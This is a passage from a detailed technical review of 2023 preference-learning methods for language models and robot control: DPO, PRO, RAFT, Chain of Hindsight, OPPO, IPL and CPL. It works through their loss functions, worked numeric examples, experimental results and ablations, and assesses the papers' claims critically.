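$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w)\big) \Big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \Big]$$

The bracket raises the log-likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The logistic function in front is a weight between 0 and 1, which is largest when the implicit rewards are in the wrong order. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.12 if the preferred response's log-ratio leads by 20, and rises to 0.88 if it trails by 20. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model gets wrong and gradually stops pushing on the rest. (A derivation in the paper's appendix swaps the two responses. The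 formula here follows the main text, which is correct.)

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a loss that has no such weight and just raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. They called it unlikelihood training, after the method of Welleck and colleagues, but it is cruder. Welleck's penalty shrinks to zero as the unwanted text becomes improbable. A log-likelihood has no lower limit, so training can always reduce the cruder loss by making the dispreferred response less probable. Cutting that response's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the loss as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand.

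On Reddit posts, the resulting model started a summary with a word or two and then repeated "when" over and over. Rafailov and colleagues attributed this to the unlimited lowering of likelihoods and left the baseline out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons. They concluded that the weight is important. But removing the weight also removes the reference model's influence, because its log-likelihoods are constants with no gradient and affect DPO's training only through the weight. A hinge loss can also prevent unlimited lowering without a smooth weight, since its gradient is zero once the margin is met.

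The weight doesn't ensure that the preferred response becomes more probable. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) analyzes the gradient and finds that the loss lowers the probability of dispreferred responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. Other researchers observed both probabilities falling during training. Song, Swamy and colleagues argue that this can be a good sign when every response in the data is mediocre, because the lost probability may go to better responses that nobody compared. It may also go to worse ones, and the loss alone doesn't show which has happened.

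### A version for full rankings

The paper's appendix extends DPO to rankings of any length by replacing Bradley-Terry with the Plackett-Luce model. In this model, a person ranks $K$ responses by choosing the best of them, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of choosing a response with reward $r$ is $e^{r}$ divided by the sum of the same exponential for the responses still available. With the basil rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of choosing C first is 67% and the chance of then choosing B over A is 73%, so the ranking C, B, A has a probability of 49%.

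Each fraction compares responses to a single prompt, so $Z$ cancels as before. If $y_1, \dots, y_K$ run from best to worst, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_j)}}$$

With two responses, this loss is the ordinary DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues didn't test it with more than two. Even when they had four ranked responses to a prompt, they turned them into six pairs. PRO, published a month later, is built around the same chain of choices.

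### Reward against KL divergence on film reviews

The first experiment tested the theory most directly, because it measured both parts of the RLHF objective. GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI language model, continued film reviews from their first two to eight tokens, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. After SFT on film reviews, the model generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. The classifier's scores were used to label 150,000 preference pairs from these continuations.

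Any method can gain reward by drifting further from the reference model, so reward alone can't show which method is better. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained 22 models with different settings, including four values of $\beta$ for DPO and four KL targets for PPO. Every 100 steps they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating both PPO with a learned reward model and two PPO implementations that received the classifier's scores directly.

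The PPO runs with direct access to the classifier had no reward-model errors, so their shortfall must have come from optimization. We can't tell from this result whether the problem was PPO itself or these particular implementations. Rafailov and colleagues improved on the off-the-shelf version by normalizing rewards and tuning it further, but other researchers later disputed how strong these baselines were.

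The pairs didn't fit DPO's assumptions, either. The continuation with the higher classifier score was always labeled as preferred, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model a choice between two nearly equal scores is close to a coin toss. If one response always wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows, and no finite gap minimizes it. DPO still outperformed the alternatives, which suggests that it can work well outside the conditions of the proof, at least on a task this simple.

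### Summaries, news articles and dialogue

The summarization experiment used the Reddit posts and human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, the same source as SLiC-HF's data. The SFT model was a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4 compared each new summary with the one the Reddit user had written. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. DPO also beat the best result from best-of-$n$ sampling, while further SFT on the preferred summaries did little better than the original SFT model.

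PPO was much more sensitive to temperature than DPO, and at high temperatures its win rate could fall to that of GPT-J without fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that they had hardly tuned $\beta$, although they set it to 0.5 for this task and 0.1 by default.

A lead of four percentage points depends heavily on the judge, so the researchers also asked volunteers to compare summaries. The table shows how often three sets of summaries beat those of PPO at temperature zero. GPT-4 judged them with two prompts. With the simple prompt, it chose the summary that better covered the important points. The concise prompt added an instruction to penalize irrelevant detail.

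| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO, temperature 0.25 | SFT, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses collected | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Agreement of GPT-4 (concise) with people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between people | 65% | Not measured | 87% |

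People preferred DPO 58% of the time. If all 272 responses were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But some volunteers judged the same summaries, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 favored PPO over DPO. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this prompt led GPT-4 to choose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. They used the concise prompt for their main results because it brought GPT-4's choices closer to people's. That is a reasonable basis for choosing, but the wording of one instruction could reverse the ranking of the two methods. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which for DPO against PPO was only about two times in three.

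The team also tested the models on unfamiliar text by having them summarize CNN/DailyMail news articles after training only on Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the dataset's own 36% of the time at temperature 0, compared with 26% for PPO. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO scored higher even though PPO had also trained on extra Reddit posts without preference labels.

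For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, on which Yuan and colleagues had also tested RRHF. No suitable SFT model existed, so they fine-tuned the open model Pythia-2.8B on the preferred replies and used the result as the reference model. This fine-tuning brings the reference model closer to whatever produced the data, which matters because DPO assumes that the reference model wrote the responses being compared.

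GPT-4 judged the new replies against the preferred replies in the dataset. DPO did about as well as or better than best-of-128 sampling, and it needed only one reply per prompt. Best-of-$n$ had stopped improving by about 128 replies. Only DPO, among the methods that needed little compute, improved on the dataset's preferred replies.

The dialogue results include no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available model that others had trained with PPO on the same dataset, but they couldn't find a prompt or temperature that made it beat the untuned Pythia model. They then used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, based on the summarization results and because both methods optimize the same reward. Best-of-128 is a strong comparison, but it can't show how well a well-run PPO model would have done on dialogue. DPO's win rate dipped slightly late in training, and they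 asked whether this was a form of reward overoptimization.

### The missing baselines

The DPO paper doesn't use RRHF or SLiC-HF as a baseline, even in its revised version. Its closest baselines are further SFT on preferred responses, which has no ranking term, and unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of dispreferred responses without limit. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes RRHF, SLiC-HF and PRO as concurrent with DPO, and researchers don't usually expect a paper to test methods that appeared while its authors were working. SLiC-HF came out only 12 days before DPO, but RRHF had been public for almost seven weeks.

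The omission matters because DPO's derivation was its main claim to superiority over a hinge loss. The experiments compared DPO with PPO, imitation and best-of-$n$ sampling, so they couldn't show whether deriving a loss from the RLHF objective produces a better model than borrowing one from text summarization.

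## June 2023: PRO extends the comparison to whole rankings

On 30 June, a month after DPO appeared, Song and colleagues, including one of RRHF's authors, posted PRO. It is built around the kind of ranking loss that Rafailov and colleagues had derived but not tested. Song's team argued that RLHF loses information when it splits a ranking into pairs, because each pair shows only that one response beat another. PRO compares the best response with all the others at once, then the second-best with everything below it, and so on down the ranking.

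### From a pair to a ranking

PRO scores a response in the same way as RRHF, by its length-normalized log-likelihood $p$. Number the responses to a prompt from best to worst. For two responses, putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$-\log \frac{e^{p_1}}{e^{p_1} + e^{p_2}}$$

This is the usual reward-model loss, with the language model's own score serving as the reward. To compare the best response with several others, Song and colleagues extended the denominator to all $n$ responses:

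$$-\log \frac{e^{p_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{p_i}}$$

Ziegler and colleagues had used this formula for reward models in 2019. It ignores the order of the responses that didn't win. PRO therefore removes the best response, applies the formula again to the ones that remain, and continues until only one is left:

$$\mathcal{L}_{PRO} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{p_i}}$$

Suppose three answers to a question about keeping cut flowers fresh, ranked from best to worst, have scores of −1.0, −1.2 and −1.6. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.301 and 0.202. The best answer's share of the total is 0.422, which adds 0.862 to the loss. Of the other two, the better one has a share of 0.599, which adds 0.513, for a total loss of 1.375. The scores already put the answers in the right order, but the loss would keep falling if the gaps between them grew.

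Multiplying the two shares gives 0.253, the probability that the Plackett-Luce model assigns to this exact ranking, and the negative logarithm of 0.253 is 1.375. PRO's loss is thus the negative log-likelihood of the ranking under Plackett-Luce, and Song and colleagues write that the match is no coincidence. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) identifies the loss as ListMLE, a 2008 loss from research on ranking search results, and notes that DPO's ranking version is ListMLE too. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) points out that PRO and DPO's ranking version differ only in how they score a response. DPO measures the change from a reference model, which PRO does not have.

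The gradient shows why PRO repeats the contrast. In the flower example, comparing the best answer with the other two raises its score at a rate of 0.58 and lowers the second-best answer's at 0.35 and the worst's at 0.23. The second-best answer falls faster than the worst because it is more probable. Comparing those two answers then raises the second-best and lowers the worst, both at a rate of 0.40. Together, the two contrasts raise the best answer at 0.58, leave the middle one almost unchanged (up 0.06) and lower the worst at 0.63.

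Like RRHF, PRO adds an SFT term on the best response, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{PRO} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$$

Song and colleagues included this term so that the model wouldn't produce worse text to get a higher score from the reward model. It also let them train LLaMA in a single stage, without the separate SFT stage that RLHF and DPO normally start with.

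The PRO paper also argues that PRO is more efficient than a reward model because it needs only $n-1$ contrasts for a ranking, whereas a reward model needs every pair (7 contrasts instead of 28 pairs for eight responses). But computing the log-likelihoods takes far more computation than combining them, and either approach needs one per response. Using similar losses, Tang and Feng (2025) found in *Beyond Pairwise* that training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of responses and hardly depended on how much of the ranking the loss used.

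### A temperature based on the reward model

A ranking doesn't show how far apart two responses are. If the best two answers are almost equally good, a loss that pushes the second one down may teach the model to avoid good text. PRO's main version therefore uses reward-model scores $r$ to set a temperature for each comparison:

$$T_{k,i} = \frac{1}{r_k - r_i} \quad (i > k), \qquad T_{k,k} = \min_{i>k} T_{k,i}$$

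In the contrast that starts with response $k$, each $p_i$ becomes $p_i / T_{k,i}$. With only two responses, both temperatures are the same, and the loss simplifies to

$$-\log \sigma\big((r_1 - r_2)(p_1 - p_2)\big)$$

The gap between the rewards multiplies the gap between the scores. The gradient on each score therefore has a magnitude of at most 0.1 for a pair whose rewards differ by 0.1, and at most 2 for a pair whose rewards differ by 2. The formula works only if the reward model agrees with the ranking. If the reward model preferred the lower-ranked response, $r_1 - r_2$ would be negative and training would lower the score of the higher-ranked response relative to the other.

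With three or more responses, the temperature has a side effect. Suppose the flower answers have rewards of 2.0, 1.9 and 0. In the contrast between the best answer and the rest, the downward push on the nearly equal second answer drops from 0.35 to 0.08, as intended. But the downward push on the worst answer also drops, from 0.23 to 0.08, and the upward push on the best answer rises from 0.58 to 1.75. The pushes no longer cancel out, because dividing the scores by different temperatures makes the loss depend on more than the differences between the scores. In this example, the temperature makes the contrast act partly like SFT on the best answer.

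*LiPO* criticizes PRO for using only the order of the responses, so that labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 count the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. This criticism is correct for PRO without the temperature, the version that a team could train on human rankings alone. The main version also uses the size of the differences, but it needs a reward model to measure them, even when people have supplied the ranking.

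### Results with two and three responses

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the same Helpful and Harmless data that the RRHF and DPO teams used. After filtering, about 161,000 pairs remained for training and 8,552 for testing. The main measure was the average score from a reward model. With only the dataset's two replies per prompt, PRO scored 55.35, DPO 52.75, RRHF 52.25 and SFT 48.83.

This result can't show that whole rankings help, because a ranking of two responses is just a pair, and PRO makes only one contrast. Its lead of 2.60 over DPO must come from some other difference, such as the length-normalized score, the SFT term, the temperature or the training settings.

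To test longer rankings, the team added a third response from another model and used a reward model to rank all three. DPO scored slightly higher than PRO when the third response came from Alpaca (59.27 to 58.72), but PRO scored higher when it came from ChatGPT (67.97 to 64.10). The DPO scores come from the version of the paper AAAI published in March 2024. The June preprint already cited DPO, but DPO had been public for only a month, so the team may have added these runs later.

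Adding a third response raised the scores of both PRO and DPO. With ChatGPT's responses, PRO gained 12.62 and DPO 11.35. With Alpaca's, PRO gained 3.37 and DPO 6.52. Most of the improvement with ChatGPT therefore seems to come from the added responses rather than the choice of loss. Song and colleagues also observed that SFT on the highest-scoring response became a competitive baseline once they added ChatGPT's responses. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that RRHF's results depended heavily on the quality of the sampled responses.

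### How much the rest of the ranking adds

Song and colleagues removed parts of PRO one at a time. The table shows each version's average reward, followed in brackets by its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with reference replies.

| Version | Two responses | Third from Alpaca | Third from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRO | 55.35 (21.54) | 58.72 (22.11) | 67.97 (23.07) |
| Best against the rest only | Same as full PRO | 58.11 (21.10) | 67.75 (22.80) |
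| No temperature | 55.04 (21.41) | 58.40 (21.34) | 68.40 (22.98) |
| No SFT term | 53.25 (9.85) | 59.71 (18.29) | 67.84 (21.84) |
| No SFT term or temperature | 46.17 (5.14) | 32.33 (2.05) | 43.16 (6.25) |

Keeping only the contrast between the best response and the rest lowered the reward by 0.61 with Alpaca's responses and by 0.22 with ChatGPT's. Song and colleagues took the drop as confirmation that modeling the whole ranking helps, but the effect is small. With ChatGPT's responses, the version with a single contrast gained 12.40 of the 12.62 points that PRO did from the third response. Removing the temperature raised the reward by 0.43 on the same data, so a difference of 0.22 may not mean much.

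The ablation also weakens the paper's explanation for why RRHF did worse on longer rankings. Song and colleagues attributed this to RRHF's pairwise comparisons, which they said miss global differences across a ranking. But RRHF compares every pair, including those below the top response, while PRO with a single contrast ignores the order of the lower responses and still performs nearly as well as full PRO.

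The SFT term and the temperature partly substitute for each other. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of DPO, describe the temperature as stabilizing training, but removing it alone changed the reward by less than half a point. Removing the SFT term alone cut BLEU by more than half on the original pairs, but lowered the reward by only 2.10. With both removed, the reward on the original pairs fell below that of plain SFT, and adding a third response lowered it further.

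Song and colleagues suggest that the temperature keeps near-equal responses from being penalized too heavily, and that the SFT term helps in a similar way by giving the best response more weight. With three responses, part of the reason may be that the temperature gives the best answer an extra push. The results without the temperature or the SFT term are also to be expected from BRIO, whose ranking loss alone had left the model unable to write summaries.

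Since the temperature made little difference when the SFT term was present, a team with human rankings could probably do without the reward model. The team would still need a way to rank any responses it added.

### Later tests of longer rankings

The ablation covers rankings of only three responses, where the full loss has just one more contrast than the reduced version. Ordering the lower responses could help more in longer rankings. Two later papers tested this with five and eight responses, using DPO's score in place of PRO's.

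Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five responses per prompt. Zhao and colleagues, in their work on ordinal preferences, trained Mistral-7B on eight. The table shows win rates in percent. Tang and Feng measured theirs against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval. Zhao and colleagues measured theirs against the model before preference training and averaged the results over four tests.

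| Paper | One pair | Best against the rest | More of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Feng | 40.24 | 48.08 | 47.69 (top two places) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 67.38 | 79.23 | 79.35 (full ranking) |

In both papers, comparing the best response with several worse ones did much better than using a single pair, and using more of the ranking made almost no further difference. For the middle column, Tang and Feng put all the responses in one denominator, as PRO does, while Zhao and colleagues averaged the loss over separate pairs. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a larger pool of worse responses matters more than varying which response counts as the better one. A single pair may contain a worse response so poor that the model learns little from rejecting it.

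Part of Tang and Feng's improvement may come from longer answers. When they adjusted the AlpacaEval win rate for length, it was 41.24% with a single pair and 41.33% with the best answer compared against the rest. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical problems, the win rate still rose from 32.6% to 35.6%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

They also tried rankings of different depths under another preference model, Mallows-RMJ, in which the chance of choosing a response depends on its place in the ranking, not the size of its reward. With five responses, using the top two places gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 53.01%, the top three 52.59% and the full ranking 51.08%. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the lower responses is harder to judge, so including it adds noise. In the flower example, most people could pick the best of five answers but might disagree about which of two mediocre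 ones should come fourth.

*LiPO* compares the Plackett-Luce loss with ordinary DPO on every pair from the same eight responses. The two were level on summarizing Reddit posts, with win rates of 67.13% and 67.09% as judged by PaLM 2-L. On the Helpful and Harmless data, DPO was slightly ahead, at 44.80% to 43.25%, while *LiPO*'s own loss, which gives more weight to pairs that matter more for the overall ranking, scored 47.90%. A ranking may therefore contain useful information that the Plackett-Luce loss doesn't use well. *LiPO* also labels the Plackett-Luce version "PRO", but that version uses DPO's score and no SFT term, so the comparison tests PRO's way of handling a ranking and not the whole method.

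### Better, worse and newer responses

Song and colleagues also extended the rankings to five responses, using different combinations of models to write the three additions. Longer rankings generally gave better results, but the gain depended on which model wrote the added responses. The first extra response from Alpaca helped and further ones added little, while each additional response from ChatGPT continued to help.

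Poor responses could also be useful. Adding one response each from Alpaca and Curie worked better than adding two from Alpaca, even though Curie, an older GPT-3 model, was weaker. Adding one each from Curie, Alpaca and ChatGPT came close to adding three from ChatGPT. Song and colleagues attributed this to diversity, since more varied bad examples show the model more kinds of behavior to avoid. This agrees with the later finding that a larger pool of worse responses helps.

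The PRO team also tried adding the model's own responses to the rankings. They split the training data into parts, and before training on each part, they had the current model write a new response to every prompt. The reward model then ranked this response among the existing ones. In the simplest version, the language model easily overfitted the reward model, as had also happened with online RRHF, so the team never let a new response take first place.

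With that restriction, the reward fell from 55.35 to 54.20 on the original pairs and from 58.72 to 57.44 with Alpaca's responses, but rose from 67.97 to 68.36 with ChatGPT's. Song and colleagues speculated that the technique works only when the language model is already strong, and that their 1.4-billion-parameter reward model may have been too small.

### Human and GPT-4 judgments

To evaluate PRO without relying on a reward model, Song and colleagues compared replies from the version trained on the original pairs with the replies people had preferred in the dataset. Three human annotators and GPT-4 judged the same sample. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders because it can favor whichever reply comes first.

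| Judge | PRO wins | Tie | PRO loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22.5% | 56.25% | 21.25% |
| GPT-4 | 55.0% | 4.37% | 40.63% |

The percentages are consistent with 80 human comparisons, 20 from each of the dataset's four parts, in which case PRO won 18, tied 45 and lost 17. Song and colleagues write that both people and GPT-4 significantly favored PRO, but a lead of one comparison is no reason to think people preferred its replies. The result fits their more modest claim that PRO's replies are comparable to the human-preferred ones, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in 80 comparisons.

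GPT-4's percentages are consistent with 160 judgments, of which PRO won 88 and lost 65. Even if all 160 were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7.5% of the time, and they were not fully independent because each pair was judged twice. GPT-4 also disagreed with the human judges about where PRO did well. On one set of helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 chose PRO 77.5% of the time, while the human judges chose it 20% of the time, chose the alternative 20% of the time and called the other 60% ties.

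Neither people nor GPT-4 compared PRO directly with DPO or RRHF in this evaluation, so PRO's lead over them is based on reward-model scores. The evaluated PRO model was also trained only on pairs, so the judgments don't show whether training on longer rankings helps.

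## January to June 2023: other attempts to simplify preference learning

Like RRHF, SLiC-HF, DPO and PRO, preference-learning methods published by at least five other teams in the first half of 2023 dropped PPO, the separate reward model or both. Two of these teams worked on language models and three on robotics and control, where a policy chooses movements instead of words.

### Feedback as text, and copies of the best answer

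Hao Liu, Carmelo Sferrazza and Pieter Abbeel of UC Berkeley posted *Chain of Hindsight* on 6 February. They put the feedback into the training text by turning each human comparison into one passage that contains both responses, with a label in words before each. For a question about removing a splinter, the passage might read "A bad answer is: squeeze it out. A good answer is: use clean tweezers." The model trains on the responses with the ordinary next-token loss and learns what kind of text follows each label. When the model is used, the prompt ends with the label for a good answer.

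This method keeps the human comparisons and the SFT loss but uses no reward model, reinforcement learning, ranking loss or sampling during training. Training makes the rejected response more probable, but only after the word "bad", so the method depends on the model distinguishing the two labels. The two responses often share phrases, so the team hid some earlier tokens at random during training to discourage the model from copying from one to the other. Human judges preferred the resulting summaries and dialogue replies to those of SFT and RLHF baselines.

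RAFT, short for Reward Ranked Fine-Tuning, appeared on 13 April, two days after RRHF. Dong, Xiong and colleagues had the current model write several responses to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best one, fine-tuned the model on those responses and repeated the cycle. RAFT keeps the reward model and the fresh samples but drops PPO's value model, advantage estimates and clipping. Sampling, scoring and training happen in separate stages, so the networks don't all have to be in memory at once. On the Helpful and Harmless data, RAFT gave LLaMA-7B a higher average reward than PPO did.

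RAFT, which Yuan and colleagues called contemporary with their own work, throws away the losing responses. Yuan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both got better results from a ranking loss than from imitating only the best responses. But their imitation runs used a single round of samples, while RAFT repeats the sampling and training, so these comparisons may understate what RAFT can achieve.

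### Preferences between recordings of robots

In control research, a person typically watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. The standard method had the same two stages as RLHF. Researchers fitted a reward function to the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, adding up the rewards over each clip, and then used that function to train a policy with reinforcement learning. This could require up to four networks: the reward function, the policy and two critics. Errors in the reward function spread to the critics and then to the policy.

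Gaon An and colleagues posted the earliest of the three alternatives in January. They scored a policy by how closely its actions match those in a clip, and trained it to match preferred clips better than rejected ones, a contrastive objective like BRIO's. The method has no reward function, but a separate network learns to predict people's choices and then labels more pairs, much as SLiC-HF's ranking model does.

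Control researchers often report scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert one. On six datasets of simulated robots running, hopping and walking, the contrastive method averaged 78.8, compared with 67.8 for the better of two methods that first learned a reward. On two datasets of a robot hand handling a pen, the contrastive method scored 75.7, compared with 48.0. The hand's actions have 24 dimensions, and the team suspected that critics perform poorly with so many.

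The preference experiments may have been added after the paper was first posted in January. These results come from a revised version that cites OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4, and the paper's earlier title referred to offline reinforcement learning in general.

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, replaced the reward with a vector. Their method, OPPO (offline preference-guided policy optimization), trains one network to summarize a recording as a vector $z$ and a policy to reproduce the recording when given that vector. It also learns a vector $z^*$ for ideal behavior, using the loss

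$$\max\big(0,\; d(z^*, z^+) - d(z^*, z^-) + m\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance, $m$ a margin, and $z^+$ and $z^-$ the vectors of the preferred and rejected recordings. This has the same form as SLiC's rank loss, with distances in place of log-likelihoods. After training, the policy receives $z^*$ and acts accordingly. OPPO resembles *Chain of Hindsight* in that the policy learns to produce both good and bad behavior and an extra input selects the good kind. The input is a phrase in one method and a learned vector in the other.

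Kang and colleagues call OPPO a one-step method because the imitation loss and the preference loss alternately update the same summarizing network. When the preference loss was kept from updating that network, the total score on three datasets fell from 200.4 to 184.2.

In OPPO's main test, a program that knew the true rewards labeled the pairs. OPPO scored 717.7 in total over nine datasets, compared with 683.0 for a transformer policy trained on a learned reward and 714.5 for one trained on the true reward. OPPO's lead over the policy trained on the learned reward came almost entirely from one simulated robot, a one-legged hopper. On the two-legged walker, OPPO was 9.5 points behind.

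OPPO's preprint appeared in May, but the work was several months older. The paper was published at ICML, a machine learning conference whose submission deadline had been in late January.

### A reward hidden in a value function

Hejna and Sadigh (2023) posted *Inverse Preference Learning* on 24 May, five days before DPO. Their method, IPL, kept more of reinforcement learning and removed only the reward network.

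IPL uses two quantities that many reinforcement learning algorithms learn anyway. The Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The value function, $V(s)$, estimates the total from state $s$ onward, before choosing an action. A reward soon is worth more than the same reward later, so each further step multiplies future rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below one. The Bellman equation links the three:

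$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. Algorithms normally use this equation to find $Q$ from the reward. Hejna and Sadigh rearranged it to find the reward from $Q$:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

This rearrangement is the inverse soft-Bellman operator. "Soft" means $V$ includes a penalty for straying from the policy that made the recordings. For a fixed policy, every reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so learning both is redundant.

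Suppose a robot arm is trying to open a drawer and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Pulling the handle has a $Q$ of 5 and leads to a state with a value of 4, so its implied reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. Pushing has a $Q$ of 3 and leads to a state with a value of 2.5, so its implied reward is 3 − 0.9 × 2.5 = 0.75. If each clip shows one of these actions, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people prefer pulling 66% of the time. When a person prefers pulling, IPL changes the Q-function to raise the predicted probability of that preference. For longer clips, IPL adds up the implied rewards within each clip.

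The preference loss alone gave poor results because nothing limited the size of the implied rewards. Hejna and Sadigh therefore added a penalty on the squared rewards. A second network learns $V$, and the policy comes from both $Q$ and $V$, so IPL still needs value learning, which DPO avoids.

Hejna and Sadigh tested their method on the same eight datasets as Kang and colleagues. Another team had collected between 100 and 500 human comparisons for each dataset. Four of the datasets come from the hopper and the walker, and four from a robot arm lifting a cube or moving a can. The table averages the published scores. The methods in the first three rows use the same reinforcement learning algorithm, Implicit Q-Learning, and Hejna and Sadigh also based IPL on it for this test.

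| Method | Hopper and walker | Robot arm | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, then reinforcement learning | 84.4 | 78.6 | 81.5 |
| Small learned reward network, then reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| Transformer reward network, then reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 74.7 | 79.2 |
| IPL | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| OPPO | 95.6 | 88.8 | 92.2 |

IPL matched the transformer reward method with less than a tenth of its parameters. Hejna and Sadigh count IPL as equal to or better than the small reward network on six of the eight datasets, but IPL's average was higher on only two. Most of the gap between the two overall averages comes from one hopper dataset, where IPL scored 74.5 and the small reward network 103.0. IPL's results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 points compared with 8.2.

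The small reward network also did as well as the true reward, so errors in the learned reward weren't lowering the two-stage method's scores on these tasks. Removing the reward network could make training simpler, but it could do little to improve the scores. OPPO's higher scores may come partly from its transformer policy, since a transformer policy with the true reward did almost as well as OPPO in Kang and colleagues' own test.

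### IPL and DPO, five days apart

IPL and DPO both start from the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model and replace the reward with an expression in terms of what they train, which is the Q-function in IPL and the policy in DPO. Both take this expression from entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying random or penalizes it for moving away from a reference policy.

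The mathematics coincides when there is only one decision. A language model answering a prompt can be treated as making a single choice, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. No next state follows, so the inverse Bellman equation reduces to $r = Q$. In the version of IPL with a KL penalty of strength $\alpha$, the value of a state is

$$V^*(s) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\big]$$

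where $\mu$ is the policy that made the recordings. With the reference model as $\mu$ and $\beta$ as $\alpha$, this is $\beta \log Z$ from DPO's derivation, or 0.77 in the basil example. IPL's formula for the best policy, $\mu(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q-V)/\alpha}$, likewise becomes DPO's formula for $\pi^*$.

DPO doesn't need to learn $V$ because it compares two responses to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $V$ and it cancels. Two robot clips usually begin in and pass through different states, so their values don't cancel and IPL has to estimate them. In a later version of their paper, Hejna and Sadigh added an appendix that describes DPO as concurrent work and as a special case of IPL. They also extended IPL to full rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, as Rafailov and colleagues had done for DPO.

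The appendix leaves out IPL's penalty on large rewards. That penalty would shrink the reward differences between responses and lead to a different policy. DPO doesn't need it to fix the zero point of the reward, because a language model's probabilities add up to one. The benchmark results in the table also come from the version of IPL built on Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates $V$ differently. DPO is therefore a special case of IPL's derivation, but not of the algorithm that produced those results.

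Both papers came from Stanford, and Stefano Ermon, one of DPO's authors, had co-written two earlier papers that Hejna and Sadigh drew on. They took the one-to-one link between rewards and Q-functions from a 2021 paper on imitation learning, and the KL-penalized objective and its value formula from *Extreme Q-Learning*, which Hejna also co-wrote. Their acknowledgements thank Div Garg and Chris Cundy, both co-authors of the 2021 paper.

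However, the papers record no contact between the two projects. The first version of IPL doesn't mention DPO, and the first version of DPO doesn't mention IPL in its main text or acknowledgements. Rafailov and colleagues describe a different starting point in their list of contributions. Archit Sharma began a discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO, and Rafailov proposed reward models that work token by token, then derived the DPO loss. Weighted regression trains a policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to better ones. Hejna and Sadigh also cite work on it for the last step of IPL.

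Hejna and Sadigh wrote in the first version of their paper that an implicit reward was more attractive for language models because their reward models are large, and they named RLHF for language as future work. Rafailov and colleagues published a method that used an implicit reward for language models five days later.

### October 2023: a joint paper

In October, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) brought together the control and language lines of research. Both IPL authors worked on it, as did two DPO authors, Rafailov and Chelsea Finn. Its method, CPL, handles sequences of decisions, as IPL does, but trains only a policy, as DPO does.

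CPL assumes that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that loses less compared with acting optimally, rather than the one with more total reward. It scores each action by its advantage, $A = Q - V$, under the best policy. Suppose neither of two clips shows the robot arm opening the drawer, but in one the arm moves toward the handle and in the other it moves away. If only opening the drawer earns a reward, both clips total zero, and the usual model predicts that people choose at random. Under CPL's assumption, they tend to prefer the clip in which the arm moves toward the handle.

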